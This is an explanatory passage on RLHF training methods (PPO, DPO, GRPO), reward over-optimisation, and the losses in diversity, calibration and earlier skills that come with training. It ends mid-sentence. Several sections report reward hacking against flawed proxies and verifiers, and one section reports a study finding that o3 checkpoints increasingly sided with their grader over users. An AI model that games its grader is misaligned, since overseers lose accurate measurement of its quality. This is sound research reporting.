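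The reward model still matters, because something has to label the new responses. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a separate preference model judged pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size. Judging responses also turned out to be a different skill from writing them. Offline policies picked the better response in the dataset's pairs 60 to 70% of the time, while online policies did so less than half the time but wrote better responses.

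The evidence on the update rule comes from Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics with a verifier, and separately on user requests with a reward model. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model. The semi-online version sampled from a copy of the policy that the team refreshed every ten updates. GPT-4o judged the last two benchmarks, which test how well a model follows instructions:

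| Method | Math500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples raised DPO's score by 5 points on Math500 and by nearly 22 on AlpacaEval 2. Switching from DPO's update to GRPO's made much less difference, sometimes raising scores and sometimes lowering them. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, online DPO also led on Arena-Hard, by 62.8 to 59.1. In mathematics, refreshing the copy of the model that generates samples only every 100 updates worked just as well, with 58.9% on Math500, but training on user requests was too unstable at that interval.

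These results suggest that new samples account for most of the advantage of online methods over offline DPO. They don't settle whether PPO's critic adds anything, because the comparison used GRPO, which has no critic, with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. Iterative DPO did badly on code in Xu and colleagues' experiments, even though it used new samples. Lanchantin and colleagues' version may have worked because, unlike Xu and colleagues, they skipped any problem for which the policy found no correct answer.

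### The comparison in 2026 and the case for DPO

Newer results still show no general winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on small models. PPO scored higher than DPO on SmolLM-3B (4.94 to 4.70), and DPO scored higher on Llama-3.2-3B (6.45 to 6.23). In each case the lower-scoring method also scored below the untuned model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview from October, supports its case for PPO with win rates of 42% and 30%, but Xu and colleagues published the same figures in 2024, so the overview adds no independent evidence.

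The main argument for DPO is that it takes less memory and time than PPO. It needs two models in memory instead of four, and because the preference pairs never change, one can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then unload it. DPO also avoids generating text during training, which took up more than 95% of PPO's training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. Their PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much to train as DPO.

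PPO can run faster, but it may then score little better than DPO. Ivison and colleagues cut a 60-hour PPO run to 12 hours by generating responses in larger batches. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

DPO is also easier to get working than PPO, because it has no critic to train badly and no mismatch between sampling and training engines. Rafailov and colleagues got their results with almost no tuning. Lambert considers this ease of use DPO's most important effect, since it let many more people experiment with training on preferences.

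DPO is not always as stable as its reputation suggests. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and had to change an optimiser setting to make this less frequent. When they kept the reference model fixed in online mathematics training, response lengths could collapse. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* adds that DPO tends to overfit noisy labels, and attributes this to the lack of a separate reward model.

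Offline training is especially attractive for agents, whose runs can involve many web searches or other slow steps. For this reason, *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train a research agent. The team sampled several runs per task from its SFT model and paired the two best with the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs. Tang and colleagues' results support this choice of data because the pairs stay close to what the model writes at the start of training.

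Offline DPO is a sensible first choice when the pairs resemble the model's own responses and the budget is small. Someone who already has a reward model or a verifier, and enough compute to sample during training, should compare PPO with online DPO, because any advantage PPO shows over offline DPO could come entirely from the fresh samples.

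## Reward over-optimisation

PPO, GRPO and online DPO train on new responses that a reward model or a program has scored. This score, called the proxy reward, stands in for the true reward, which is the quality people want. If training continues long enough, the proxy reward often keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. In an extreme case, the two failed runs in the replication by Huang and colleagues earned more training reward than the working ones.

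### How a good reward model leads training astray

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses from an existing model, usually the SFT model, and is reasonably accurate on similar responses. Training then makes the policy more likely to write responses that score highly. Some of these responses are good, but the reward model overrates others. Early in training, the score rises mostly because the responses improve. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, the main way left to raise the score is to write more of the overrated responses. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of response rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

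Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible responses. The proxy reward is 60% true reward and 40% a score for something irrelevant:

| Response | Probability under the reference model | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks good on samples from the reference model. It ranks two different responses correctly 92% of the time, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.88. Its only mistakes involve C, which is the worst response but also the rarest.

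Lowering the penalty coefficient $\beta$ gives these optimal policies under the KL-penalised objective:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
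| Close to 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, probability moves mainly from B to A, and both rewards rise. By $\beta = 0.035$, B has almost no probability left, so the proxy reward can rise further only if probability moves from A to C. Replacing A with C gains 0.02 of proxy reward and loses 0.5 of true reward. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.008, the policy has a lower true reward than the reference model, although its proxy reward is higher than at any larger $\beta$.

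Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if a proxy adds a constant to every true reward, all its scores are wrong but the ranking is unchanged, so selecting by score does no harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy overrates responses that the policy can reach.

### Gold reward models and the shape of the curve

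Measuring over-optimisation requires many estimates of the true reward, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and used the gold model's scores as the true reward. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

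They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The returned responses follow a different distribution from single samples, so this also counts as drift. The usual formula for the KL divergence between the two distributions is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 0.6 for $n = 4$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

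One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With $n = 10$ and a small proxy, best-of-n returned "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With $n = 100$ it returned a sentence about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Scores on a single prompt jump up and down as $n$ grows, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score with two formulas, and setting the slope of each to zero gives its peak:

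| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(a - b\,d)$ | $d(a - b\log d)$ |
| Value of $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how much drift helps at first, and $b$ measures how quickly that benefit fades. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well up to $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula cannot be right near $d = 0$, because its slope there is infinite.

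PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for its gold score to peak and then fall. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, so it is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimised. At equal KL divergence, one method may still be improving while the other is past its peak. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

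### Larger reward models, more data and the cause of the fall

Larger reward models helped PPO by lowering $b$, which fell smoothly with size while $a$ stayed almost the same. Small changes in $b$ move the peak a long way because the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$. With invented values of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, PPO peaks at a KL divergence of 55 and a gold score of 1.48. If $b$ falls by 10%, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 106 and a score of 1.86. A small error in estimating $b$ would therefore put the stopping point far from the true peak.

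More comparisons also raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. New data helped more than repeating the same data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over those comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The team tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

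Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. Then the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, so the proxy score is too high, but a higher score still means a better response. For the true reward to fall, the errors must grow or change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the reward model would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

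The gold model used in place of people was a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, as were the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment also cannot detect cases in which labellers choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty limits drift, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not give a better policy for the same drift. They trained with several penalty coefficients, and the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A larger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against drift, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at that point.

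The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so the team switched it off in all their other PPO experiments. They warn that the result may depend heavily on the settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and reward model.

If the result holds more widely, the penalty is mainly a convenience. A penalised run settles at some distance from the reference model, while someone has to choose a checkpoint from an unpenalised run. Choosing the right coefficient or checkpoint requires some measurement of the true reward, because neither is visible in the proxy reward.

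### How much training the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a random fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

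$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

This combines two bounds, one for drift and one for data. The bound for drift holds even if the policy is chosen with full knowledge of the true rewards. For any positive number $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimising over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For example, always picking one of $n$ equally likely responses gives a KL divergence of $K = \log n$, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ in expectation.

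The bound for data holds no matter how far the policy drifts. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. Its expected reward is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$ above average. Aouad and colleagues also show how to choose the comparisons so that a policy gets within a constant factor of the combined bound.

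The test of the formula used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the measured outcome was the highest gold score that each proxy could produce. The predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95 to 96% when they did. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

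However, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The data clearly show that returns diminish quickly, but are much weaker evidence for the square root. Each fit also uses only ten trained reward models.

The two bounds are equal when $K = \log(1 + 2pM)$. A smaller KL budget does not make full use of the data, and a larger one adds only the risk of over-optimisation, because it cannot raise the bound further. If $p$ were 1, the bounds would be equal at a KL divergence of 8.7 for 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. A hundred times as much data would therefore justify a 53% larger KL budget and raise the maximum gain by 24%.

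Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, so the formula can only suggest how far to move a known stopping point. If a pilot run did best at a KL divergence of 6, four times as many comparisons would raise the suggested stopping point by $\log 4$, or about 1.4, to 7.4. Without a KL penalty, reaching it would take only about 11% more training steps, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO's KL divergence then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

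This is a rough guide for PPO at best, because Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and policy tilting. Tilting takes 8,192 responses from the starting policy and reweights them by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the optimum that PPO aims for, but it cannot produce a response outside that sample. PPO can make a response common even if the starting policy would almost never write it, so it may reach errors in the reward model that neither tested method could.

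### DPO, GRPO and flawed checks

If over-optimisation came from PPO's way of updating the policy, other methods might avoid it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

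As KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak constraint often reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also fitted these curves well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

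DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so its over-optimisation must have a somewhat different cause. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to DPO's known weakness with responses outside the preference pairs, and found that IPO and SLiC share this weakness. In a toy problem with one pair of short sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Over-optimisation is also harder to notice in DPO. With PPO, one can compare the proxy reward with human judgements during training. In these experiments, neither DPO's loss nor its accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to the win rate. Finding the best checkpoint therefore requires sampling responses and judging them, which offsets some of the work DPO saves.

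GRPO fails in the same way when its score is bad enough. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions. The score counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but the score kept rewarding length beyond the 256-token limit, so many responses may have run out of space. The trained model got 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered right, compared with 55.6% before training, but that is too few questions to show that its legal reasoning was unharmed. This is also a single run with a score that nobody would use in practice, so it shows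 what GRPO does with a bad proxy but provides little evidence of how quickly a reasonable one would stop being useful.

Checks that look objective can fail too. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a flawed verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds gave the same pattern after only 320 sampled responses per run. More than half of the answers that the verifier accepted from the starting model were already wrong, so training only had to make a common error more common, which can happen with little drift from the starting model.

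### Learning what the grader rewards

In all these cases, training can reinforce high-scoring responses even if the model has not learned how the scoring works. A capable model might instead learn to infer what its grader rewards and optimise its responses for that. This would be more worrying because the model could apply the same strategy to a new grader with different flaws.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what models believe about their graders. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents describing a grader that wanted one thing and users or developers who wanted another, so that the model's behaviour would show which it followed. Describing only the grader's preferences would not be enough, because a model that learns its grader rewards a certain style of code and then uses that style may have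 concluded that users like it too.

The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that the tendency can grow during reinforcement learning, though it comes from one run and does not measure how much the quality of ordinary answers suffered.

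It also limits how far the earlier curves can be trusted. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy, which theirs were too weak to do. When a model follows a grader's known preferences, its errors no longer depend only on which responses it finds by chance, though this is not yet manipulation.

### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward for responses whose scores vary widely between them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores. Suppose the five scores for a response are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. The first method takes the mean, 1.4, which the outlier still raises. The second, worst-case method takes the minimum,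 0.9. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which gives 1.08 with a multiplier of 0.5.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" followed Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. There was no over-optimisation when the ensemble's lowest score was used or when the average score was penalised for variance between models, but using the average alone still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

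Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The worst-case and variance rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably hurt performance. With noisy labels and a single reward model, stopping the gold score from declining took a coefficient 20 times larger, 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. The ensemble also helped when the reward model was about as large as the policy, so its benefit was not limited to very small reward models.

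Ensembles cannot correct an error that all their members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, as more reward models are averaged, the resulting policy approaches the one that is optimal for the average reward. If that average is biased, the policy will be too. Averaging five models reduces independent errors by a factor of about 2.2 but leaves a shared bias unchanged. The worst-case rule has the same weakness because it needs at least one member that does not overrate the response.

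Reward models in an ensemble often share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Even the better ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes. Separate pretraining runs also cost far more than repeated fine-tuning, so few teams could afford these ensembles.

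### Constrained training and fresh comparisons

Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for a target reward instead of the highest possible reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. A first run without a KL penalty finds the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. A second run then searches for the policy closest to the reference model that reaches this score, using a multiplier to adjust the weight of the reward during training.

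In the example with responses A, B and C, the target would be 0.619, and the closest policy that reaches it is the one with the highest true reward in the table, 0.862. The method would avoid the fall, but it would not correct the reward model's score for C, so it cannot move the peak. It also needs enough measurements of the true reward to find the peak. Anyone who has those measurements could instead keep the best checkpoint from the first run, and Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty suggests that this might work about as well.

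Fresh preference data addresses the cause more directly. After the policy has trained for a while, people compare its responses, and a new reward model learns from those comparisons. In the example, only 4% of random pairs from the reference model compare C with another response, but 36% of pairs from the policy with $\beta = 0.01$ do, so the new labels would soon show that C is bad.

Gao and colleagues extended their PPO formula to $k$ rounds of this kind, each covering an equal share of the total distance $d$:

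$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Compared with a single round, this adds $b\,d\log k$. The formula assumes that every round has the same coefficients as the first and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round. Under those assumptions, four rounds that each stop at their peak gain four times as much as one round, but that pattern won't hold for long. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds, but that the gains began to level off after about three.

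A few thousand new labels on a trained policy's responses could help more than the same number of additional labels on the SFT model's responses. Aouad and colleagues' bound does not rule this out, because it assumes that comparisons are chosen without information about the rewards. Comparisons of a trained policy's responses break this assumption, since training has already shifted the policy towards responses that scored well.

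## What gets worse as the reward rises

Over-optimisation happens because the score is wrong, but training can also damage qualities that even an accurate score doesn't measure. For instance, a reward model grades one response at a time, so it can't detect that the policy now gives everyone nearly the same answer.

### Less varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. The PPO model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but there was no clear difference in contradiction. Summaries of different posts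 also became more alike, but only slightly.

The same study, with GPT-4 as the judge, found that PPO did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs. PPO beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news articles. Neither model had trained on news articles, and both did worse on them by about the same amount. PPO also beat SFT throughout a separate test on user instructions, but its performance dropped much less than SFT's only on the hardest change of input, which was to requests with several steps that build on one another.

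Kirk and colleagues reported the loss of diversity only for summaries. In their first tests on the instruction-following models, they found no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts and those models wrote long ones.

A newer study puts more of the blame on SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

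| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, which may explain why it lost so much diversity early. Reinforcement learning reduced diversity only slightly on average, although on GSM8K the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's diversity at this stage. These runs show that a varied base model can stay varied through reinforcement learning, but they used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so they don't overturn the PPO result on summaries.

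Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers and not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone and found that 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on a set of programming problems. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of diversity research, cites a study by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models wrote code in more uniform ways but produced a larger number of distinct valid programs, mainly because more of their programs were valid.

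The loss of diversity is harder to justify for stories. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge comparing individual stories preferred theirs more than 97% of the time.

### Skills from earlier training

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made InstructGPT worse at several standard benchmarks, a loss they called an "alignment tax". These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

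| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows their remedy. They added a term to PPO's objective that rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text:

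$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

A weight $\gamma$ of 27.8 worked for every model size, and the labellers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value. The extra text doubled the training time and undid some of PPO's gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true answers fell from 75.5% to 71.2%. With a prompt that told the model to decline when unsure, the share fell from 94.4% to 61.0%.

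A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a coefficient 100 times the usual one failed to restore the two reading scores, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty measures drift only on responses to the training prompts, which were customers' requests, so it does not directly protect performance on translation or reading tests.

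In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on its own highest-scoring responses and tracked its performance on other tasks. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. Early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights all reduced these declines, but also reduced the reward.

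Averaging the model's weights from before and after this training gave a better compromise than nearly all the other remedies:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers hold basic features, such as word meanings, which both kinds of task use. Their final method chooses a separate $\alpha$ for each third. At least part of the alignment tax on Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, was avoidable, because this method raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

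More recent work finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes this to training on the policy's own samples, which keeps the policy closer to the base model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently reaches a similar result and finds that training on samples from a slightly older policy also reduces forgetting.

This seems to contradict the InstructGPT table, where reading and translation scores fell far more with PPO than with SFT. But the PPO models started from SFT models, so their scores include the damage from SFT, and they had also improved more at the new task. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the advantage in *RL's Razor* as holding when the two methods do equally well on the new task. The InstructGPT result still shows that PPO can weaken a model's earlier skills, but it is poor evidence that SFT would have brought the same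 improvement with less damage.

### Longer answers

Reward models often give higher scores to long answers. In their survey, Wang and colleagues count verbosity among the features that remain when training reduces many human judgements to one number. A policy can also change the length of its answers more easily than the quality of its reasoning.

One can estimate how much of a reward gain comes from length by comparing answers of similar length before and after training. Suppose short answers score 0.2 on average before training and 0.3 after, long ones go from 0.8 to 0.9, and the share of long answers rises from 20% to 70%. The average reward then rises from 0.32 to 0.72. If the share of long answers had stayed at 20%, the average would have reached only 0.42, so three-quarters of the gain came from writing more long answers.

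Some of the gain that comes with longer responses is still worthwhile, because some questions need a longer answer. In the replication by Huang and colleagues, PPO still beat SFT when their responses were of similar length. PPO also doesn't always lengthen responses, and Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs produced very short ones. Comparing responses of similar length is useful whether PPO lengthens or shortens them.

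Length also complicates the evidence on diversity. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* lists a 2025 result in which aligned models gave more similar answers to the same question, but each answer was longer and covered more points of view.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 60% are right about 60% of the time. Training for reward works against this. Suppose a model is given many questions that look alike to it, each with two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. A calibrated reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and is right in 52% of its samples.

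With a reward of 1 for a right answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1}$, or about 7.4. Accuracy rises to 58%, but the model now gives 92% probability to an answer that is still right only 60% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument about preferences. If 60% of people prefer response A to B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A odds of 1.5. The optimal policy raises these odds to the power $1/\beta$. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1, A's probability rises to 98%, though only 60% of people prefer it. According to the paper, PPO-style training and DPO both tend to produce models that are highly confident whether or not they are right.

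### Helpfulness and harmlessness

As a policy gets better at following instructions, it also follows harmful ones more closely. Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT scored 0.196 for toxicity and GPT-3 scored 0.233. With no such instruction, the scores were almost equal, at 0.234 and 0.231. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic, scoring 0.400 to GPT-3's 0.285.

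The team also showed the model answering potentially harmful requests, and attributed this to prioritising helpfulness in the training data. PPO made the model do what the labellers had preferred, so a better optimiser would probably have produced the same behaviour or more of it. Iterative DPO showed the opposite failure in Xu and colleagues' comparison, giving safe but unhelpful answers.

### One attempt or many

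Reasoning models raise a similar conflict. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Averaged over problems, pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls:

| Policy | Success on an easy problem | Success on a hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 99.7% |
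| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 54.8% |

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models beat models trained with verifiable rewards when both get many attempts, according to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues. This suggested that the training makes known solutions more reliable at the expense of rarer ones, and doesn't teach new ones.

Later work mostly accepts the pattern but does not treat it as inevitable. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the loss frequent, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) says only that training can reduce pass@k. A loss over many attempts is also hard to detect on an easy benchmark. In the Olmo 3 study, every model solved 94 to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts, although the base model got only 56% right with a single answer, compared with 93% for the Think model.

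The trained policy in the table is the better choice for someone who sees a single answer. The loss matters more to someone who can run a hundred programs through a reliable set of tests, and who should therefore prefer the untrained policy.

### Why a new algorithm often inherits the losses

For a given reward, reference model and $\beta$, the KL-penalised objective has one best policy. Two algorithms that reach it produce the same responses with the same probabilities, and therefore with the same diversity, length, calibration and toxicity. A better algorithm could reach that policy faster, but would not change the trade-offs.

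GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply this argument to diversity. They say the objective causes collapse, whatever algorithm optimises it, and give two reasons. First, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, scoring 0.01 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds relative to the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Second, equally rewarded responses keep their relative odds from the reference model, so a good response that was rare there stays rare compared with equally good, more common ones.

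The argument explains overconfidence and dominance by the majority well, since both appear in the exact optimum, but it explains lost skills less completely. Lin and colleagues found similar trade-offs with DPO, PPO and fine-tuning on the best samples, even though the last has no KL penalty in its objective. Training methods can therefore cause similar losses of skill without sharing an optimum, perhaps because all three change the same weights using the same narrow set of prompts.

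### Losses that the best policy would not have

The fall in pass@k is a clear exception. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy's chance of solving a training problem is

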